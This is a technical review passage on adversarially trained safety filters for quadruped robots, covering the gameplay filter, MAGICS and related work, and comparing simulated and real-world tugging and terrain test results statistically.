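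A simulated win is even weaker evidence, because the adversary can miss ways to make the fallback fail. The car's learned adversary missed 12% of the states where failure was possible, and nobody can compute the equivalent figure for the walking robots. This is a weakness of the method because a safety guarantee depends on the actions the filter allows, and the filter has better evidence for the actions it overrides.

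The rollout is still easier to examine than a critic, because an engineer can replay a match, see which push caused the fall and check whether the simulated contact with the ground looks right. Nguyen and colleagues also report that their critic was often unreliable or too cautious. They argue that with a rollout, the simulator predicts the fallback's behaviour well, so nearly all the uncertainty lies in the adversary.

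### Do the timings fit together?

The match ran on one core of an Intel i7 processor in an offboard computer. The robot called it over a wireless link about 3.5 times a second, and the link accounted for about 70% of the delay.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the 10-step rule. At 0.01 seconds per step, a decision should last 0.1 seconds, but 3.5 calls a second are 0.29 seconds apart, or about 29 steps. If the robot keeps following the last decision until a new one arrives, it may follow the task policy for almost three times as long as the match did, and the extra time would be unchecked.

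The real robot's control loop may have been slower than the simulated one. In the first version of the paper, from May 2024, Nguyen and colleagues reported about 35 cycles a second, with each decision lasting a single step. If the robot took 35 steps a second and called the filter every 10 steps, it would call the filter exactly 3.5 times a second. But 300 steps would then last 8.6 seconds on the robot, not the 3 seconds they report.

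Most of the delay looks avoidable. If each call starts when the last one ends, the wireless link takes about 0.2 seconds and the computation about 0.09. The computation alone would fit within the 0.1 seconds allowed. The Go2 has a second computer on board, but its processor runs at half the clock speed. If that doubled the computing time, a decision would take about 0.17 seconds, which is faster than over the link but still too slow for the 10-step rule. Nguyen and colleagues expect the total delay on board to be similar or somewhat lower.

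Allowing longer matches doesn't necessarily slow the filter much. In the first version, the response time hardly changed when the horizon grew from 10 to 300 steps, presumably because most matches reached the target set and ended early.

### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

The gameplay filter either accepts the task policy or replaces it completely. By contrast, *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, April 2026) describes a filter that changes the action only as much as safety requires. It looks for the action closest to the task policy's proposal that keeps enough of the current safety value, even under the worst push a learned adversary can find.

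For example, suppose the state has a value of 0.1 and the filter must preserve at least 90% of that value at each step. The filter rejects any action that could lower the value below 0.09. A filter that switches only when the next value would be negative could let the value fall from 0.1 to 0 in one step. The new filter starts correcting earlier and more gently, so the robot slows down as it approaches the boundary of the safe set.

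In 50 simulated trials with a Go2 under pushes of up to 50 newtons, the robot stayed safe in 100% with the gameplay filter, 38% with a filter that switches according to the learned value, and 16% with no filter. Oh and colleagues attribute the value-based filter's poor result to errors in the learned value, which do more harm when the filter waits until the last moment to switch. The value-based filter also switched back and forth so often that the robot barely moved forward. With only 50 trials, the gameplay filter's true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%.

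The 38% figure does not apply to the gameplay filter, because the comparison used a different switching filter. The gameplay filter simulates a match instead of relying on a learned value. The criticism of abrupt switching still applies, and a target set that the robot can stay in does not prevent it. Holding each decision for 10 steps limits how often the gameplay filter can switch, but each switch still replaces the whole action.

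To make gentler corrections, the filter has to compare many possible actions at every step. A critic can score each one almost instantly, while the gameplay filter would need to simulate a separate match for each. The April method therefore relies again on the kind of learned value that Nguyen and colleagues had found unreliable. It provably keeps the robot safe from every state in the safe set if the value is exact. With learned networks, the paper's proof covers only disturbance policies close to the learned adversary, and only if no nearby policy is more damaging. Oh and colleagues suggest simulated matches as one way to check the learned filter while the robot is running.

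## What the tests on two walking robots showed

Nguyen and colleagues tested the gameplay filter on two four-legged robots, the Spirit S40 from Ghost Robotics and the Go2 from Unitree. They trained each robot's fallback policy and adversary in simulation, on flat ground, with forces of up to 50 newtons on the torso. They then used the filter on the real robots with no further training (zero-shot). A run failed if any part of the robot except its feet touched the ground. The filters had no cameras and used only the robot's posture, speed and joint angles, plus, on the Go2, sensors that detect which feet are on the ground.

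The task policy was a handwritten walking gait, and the robot had to reach a goal on the far side of the test area. In the tugging test, a person pulled on a rope tied to the torso. A force meter recorded the pull 1,000 times a second and gave warnings at 40 and 50 newtons, though many tugs were well above 50 newtons. In the other test, which was deliberately outside the operational design domain (ODD), the robot had to cross a 2-by-4-metre area with a 15-degree slope along one edge and two foam mounds, 5 and 15 cm high.

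### The Spirit S40

On the S40, the researchers compared the gameplay filter with a critic filter and with the task policy on its own. Both filters used the same fallback, so they differed only in their criterion for overriding the task policy. The researchers had tuned the critic's threshold in simulation and kept it unchanged on the robot.

| | Gameplay filter | Critic filter | No filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
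| Safe runs under tugging | 7/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| Tugs withstood | 53/56 | 22/28 | 6/16 |
| Time to goal under tugging | 26.3 s | 26.8 s | never reached |
| Safe runs on uneven ground | 10/10 | 5/10 | 5/10 |
| Time to goal on uneven ground | 41.2 s | 33.5 s | 16.4 s |

The times are averages over successful runs. On uneven ground, the robot took two and a half times as long with the gameplay filter as without one, which is a serious drawback if the robot has a job to finish. The critic filter doubled the time without reducing falls.

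The 10/10 on uneven ground is the more surprising result, because the gameplay filter simulated every match on a flat floor, even when the robot was on the slope or the mounds. The allowance for 50-newton pushes seems to have been large enough to cover the difference in terrain. The theory doesn't guarantee this, and a steeper slope might have exceeded the allowance.

When the robot was tugged, the filter failed at or very near its design limit of 50 newtons. Of the 56 tugs, 35 were at most 10% over the limit, and two of those made the robot fall. In one failed run no tug was stronger than 52.7 newtons, so the one that ended the run was at most about 5% over the limit and may have been under it. If we hold robots to the standard of elevators, as Nguyen and colleagues want, this is uncomfortably close to failing under conditions the filter was designed to handle.

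Yet only one of the 21 tugs above 110% of the bound made the robot fall, and in its successful runs the robot withstood up to 70.5 newtons. A tug's strength was evidently a poor predictor of a fall, and what the legs were doing at the time probably mattered more.

Ten runs per controller are enough to show that the gameplay filter helps, but not that it beats the critic filter under tugging. If the gameplay filter made no difference, a gap as wide as 7/10 against 0/10 would occur in about 0.3% of such experiments, whereas two equally good filters would differ by at least three runs more than a third of the time. The result on uneven ground is stronger evidence that the gameplay filter is better, since equally good filters would produce such a gap only about 3% of the time. The gameplay filter also failed on fewer tugs, 5% against the critic's 21%, but tugs within a run are not independent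 trials, and a person decided how hard and when to pull.

That person also approximates the worst case poorly. The simulated adversary can change the direction and location of its force every hundredth of a second, which nobody can do with a rope. Hand-pulled runs can therefore expose a failure inside the ODD, but even many safe runs would not show that the filter withstands every allowed force.

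### The Go2

Nguyen and colleagues moved the method to the Go2 by swapping the robot model in the simulator, adding four inputs for foot contact and training again with the same settings. This supports their claim that the method needs little hand-tuning for a new robot.

This test compared the gameplay filter with Unitree's own walking controller. The filtered robot stayed safe in 8/10 runs and Unitree's controller in 7/10. Both scored 5/5 inside the 50-newton bound, so all the falls came from stronger forces. A difference of one run is too small to show which is better, and because both had perfect scores inside the filter's ODD, the test could not show an advantage for the filter there. The results suggest that a crude gait with an automatically trained filter can roughly match a commercial controller when someone pulls on the robot.

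### How hard a pull each policy could take

In a separate test on the S40, the researchers pulled the robot with a rope from the left and the right, at a low and a high angle, to find the largest force each policy could withstand. They often could not find the limit, because the robot moved towards the pull and the rope went slack. The table gives forces in newtons and uses "≥" where they did not find the limit.

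| Policy | Left, low | Left, high | Right, low | Right, high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned fallback network | ≥100.5 | ≥150.3 | ≥121.6 | ≥121.9 |
| Stance controller | ≥151.9 | ≥173.7 | ≥140.3 | ≥142.6 |
| Network and stance controller together | ≥87.1 | ≥61.1 | ≥99.3 | ≥59.1 |
| Trained with domain randomisation | 46.4 | 43.0 | 57.2 | ≥72.1 |
| Task policy | 83.2 | 96.9 | ≥82.8 | 59.0 |

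The policy trained with domain randomisation, which faced random forces instead of an adversary, failed at 43 newtons from the left, which is within the bound. The adversarially trained network withstood at least 100 newtons from every direction. The first version of the paper reports more than about 150 newtons from all directions, but its table supports that figure for only one of the four directions.

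Having a stable stance to aim for seems to have mattered at least as much as training against an adversary. The researchers also tested a policy that ISAACS had trained only to avoid failure, with no target to reach. It overreacted and flipped the robot before anyone pulled on it. Policies trained with ordinary rewards did the same, including one trained against an adversary.

The simple stance controller has the highest figures because a robot that crouches and holds still is hard to pull over. A test of maximum force therefore favors standing still. It hardly measures the learned network's main job, which is to bring a moving robot into that crouch. The row for the network and stance controller together describes the fallback that the filter actually used. With that fallback the robot never fell, but the pullers only managed to apply between 59 and 99 newtons.

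### A new attacker for every controller

The harshest test took place in simulation. For each controller, Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary solely to make that controller fail. They played every controller against every adversary, 1,000 games per pair, and added two kinds of random force. The table gives the percentage of games in which the robot stayed safe.

| Controller | Adversary built for the fallback | For the task policy | For the gameplay filter | For the critic filter | Random forces |
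| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fallback network alone | 37 | 38 | 17 | 44 | 85–88 |
| Task policy alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Gameplay filter | 42 | 35 | 3 | 45 | 84–89 |
| Critic filter | 37 | 34 | 10 | 44 | 86 |

The gameplay filter kept the robot safe in 84–89% of games under random forces, 35–45% of games against adversaries built for other controllers, and 3% of games against its own adversary.

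Nguyen and colleagues read this as a sign of strength, because a filter that is hard to beat forces its adversary to learn better attacks. The adversary trained on the gameplay filter was indeed the most damaging for the fallback and the critic filter too.

That is plausible, but it means that the other adversaries were not very good. The critic filter stayed safe in 44% of games against the adversary trained to beat it, but in only 10% against one that had not been trained against it. An adversary trained against a particular filter should do at least as well as one that wasn't, so its training must have stopped well short of the worst case. Comparing the controllers' lowest scores is therefore fairer than comparing their scores against their own adversaries. The lowest scores are 17% for the fallback alone, 10% for the critic filter and 3% for the gameplay filter. On this evidence, the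 gameplay filter's worst case is no better than those of the other two controllers, though more capable adversaries might lower their scores as well.

The attackers probably stayed within the 50-newton limit, so the test was likely fair in that respect. They came from the same training procedure as the filter's own adversary, with the same set of allowed forces.

The starting states are harder to dismiss. If the robot is already toppling when a game begins, no filter can save it, and the researchers could not exclude such games because they did not have the true safe set. The results suggest there were many. The adversary built for the fallback appears to be the same one that the gameplay filter simulates, since the paper uses the same symbol for both. A filter that simulates the actual attack should lose few games that its fallback could have won from the start, yet the gameplay filter lost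 58% of its games. The low percentages in the table therefore don't measure how often the filter fails when the robot starts out standing securely.

But hopeless starting states can't explain the filter's 3% survival rate. The fallback network alone survived 17% of games against the same adversary, so if all controllers started from the same mix of states, at least that many games were winnable. With the filter on, the robot lost most of these. It must have kept walking when it should have crouched, because the actual attack differed from the one in the simulated match. One would expect this weakness in a filter that checks only one opponent.

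Nguyen and colleagues note that adversarial training is not guaranteed to converge, so both the fallback and the adversary may not be close to the best possible. They advise against relying on the method alone to keep a truly safety-critical system safe.

### MAGICS and the problem of convergence

Fisac's group addressed the convergence problem in *MAGICS*, which appeared in September 2024, four months after the first version of the gameplay paper. ISAACS updates each of its three networks as if the other two were fixed. MAGICS changes this in two ways.

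The first change concerns the two policies. The adversary takes larger learning steps than the fallback, by a factor $\tau$. A small example shows why this can help. Suppose each policy is a single number, $\theta$ for the fallback and $\psi$ for the adversary, and the score is

$$J=\tfrac12\theta^2+2\theta\psi+\tfrac12\psi^2,$$

which the fallback tries to raise and the adversary tries to lower. The adversary's best reply to any $\theta$ is $\psi=-2\theta$. That leaves a score of $-1.5\,\theta^2$, so the fallback should choose $\theta=0$. If both players take small steps of the same size, they circle around this solution and never reach it. If the adversary's steps are twice as large, they spiral in. ISAACS already had a similar idea when it updated the adversary more often, but without a proof that the players would settle.

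The second change concerns the critic. When the critic's parameters $\omega$ change, both policies will shift in response, and this affects how wrong the critic's predictions are. Suppose the critic lowers its score for braking. The fallback may then start to swerve instead, and the critic may be even worse at predicting what happens after a swerve. MAGICS takes this into account before it makes the change. If $L$ is the critic's error, and $\theta^*$ and $\psi^*$ are the policies' best responses to the critic, the update follows

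$$D_\omega L=\nabla_\omega L+\nabla_\omega\theta^*\,\nabla_\theta L+\nabla_\omega\psi^*\,\nabla_\psi L.$$

ISAACS uses only the first term. In the soft actor-critic version, which the robot training builds on, computing the other two terms exactly makes each step take about 10.5 times as much computation as an ordinary step. The group used an approximation that takes about 1.8 times as much. The proof assumes that any errors in the updates are random and average out to zero. The approximation's errors may not, so the proof does not strictly cover the version they ran.

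The theorem shows that training will almost surely converge to a local equilibrium if the three networks start close enough to it, $\tau$ is large enough and the learning rates shrink in the right way. It doesn't establish how close they must start, or that networks with random starting values will ever get there. At a local equilibrium, no small change to the adversary would make it more damaging, but a completely different attack might still topple the robot. Convergence therefore removes one reason to distrust the learned policies, but it doesn't show that the adversary is the worst case.

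In simulations, policies trained with MAGICS did better than those trained with the ordinary method, but by varying amounts. In a pendulum game, the soft actor-critic version of MAGICS won 0.5 to 5 percentage points more often, depending on the adversary. With a running robot, it earned about 50% more reward.

On a real Go2, the group compared MAGICS with ISAACS after training both for 1.5 million steps with forces of up to 50 newtons. A person tugged the robot from different angles. With the MAGICS policy, the robot stayed up for the full 25 seconds and withstood a peak above 120 newtons, while with the ISAACS policy it fell under a weaker tug. Withstanding more than twice the training limit is impressive, but the paper plots only one sequence of tugs for each policy, and the sequences differed. Both policies also ran inside a filter that relies on the critic's value, so we can't tell from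 this test how a gameplay filter would do with a MAGICS adversary.

### From tugs to a human opponent

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGICS to a harder task, a touchdown game between a Go2 and a person. The Go2 had to reach a line before time ran out when attacking, and stop the person from doing so when defending. It lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The adversary in the filter's training was now an opposing player instead of a force on the torso. Fisac is not an author of the paper, but Nguyen and Haimin Hu, a joint first author of the MAGICS paper, supervised the work.

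The researchers first trained the filter with MAGICS, then trained the playing policy with the filter always on. They used the gentler method of Oh and colleagues to override actions. On the real robot, the Go2 stayed safe in 8/10 games as attacker and 9/10 as defender, and won 7/10 in each role. In simulation, it stayed safe in 88% of games with an attacker and a defender, and in 90% of games in which both robots raced for a touchdown. The filter therefore still allowed a safety violation in about one game in ten, even though its training method has a convergence proof. The paper's theorem that filtering need not make a player easier to exploit assumes perfect filters.

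Wu and colleagues also added the filter to policies that had trained without it, which bears on whether a filter can work with any task policy. In the attack-and-defence game, the most successful of these policies won 68% of its simulated games without the filter and 46% with it, and the filter made it no safer. In the symmetric game, adding the filter raised safety by up to 22 percentage points, but win rates changed little. The policy that had trained with the filter won more than three quarters of its games in both versions. Unlike a perfect filter, this learned one needed a task policy that had trained with it.

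The touchdown robot relied on two base stations at the corners of the field, rather than its own sensors, to locate its opponent. The stations tracked devices on the robot and the person. The gameplay filter's tests were also limited, because the filter had no cameras and could not see a step, a slope or a bystander. Nguyen and colleagues left vision out to keep the demonstration simple and expect later filters to include it. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) replaces the physics simulator with a world model, a neural network that learns from data to predict what will happen next. The adversary disturbs the model's predictions, and training ends a predicted run once it reaches situations that the data do not cover.
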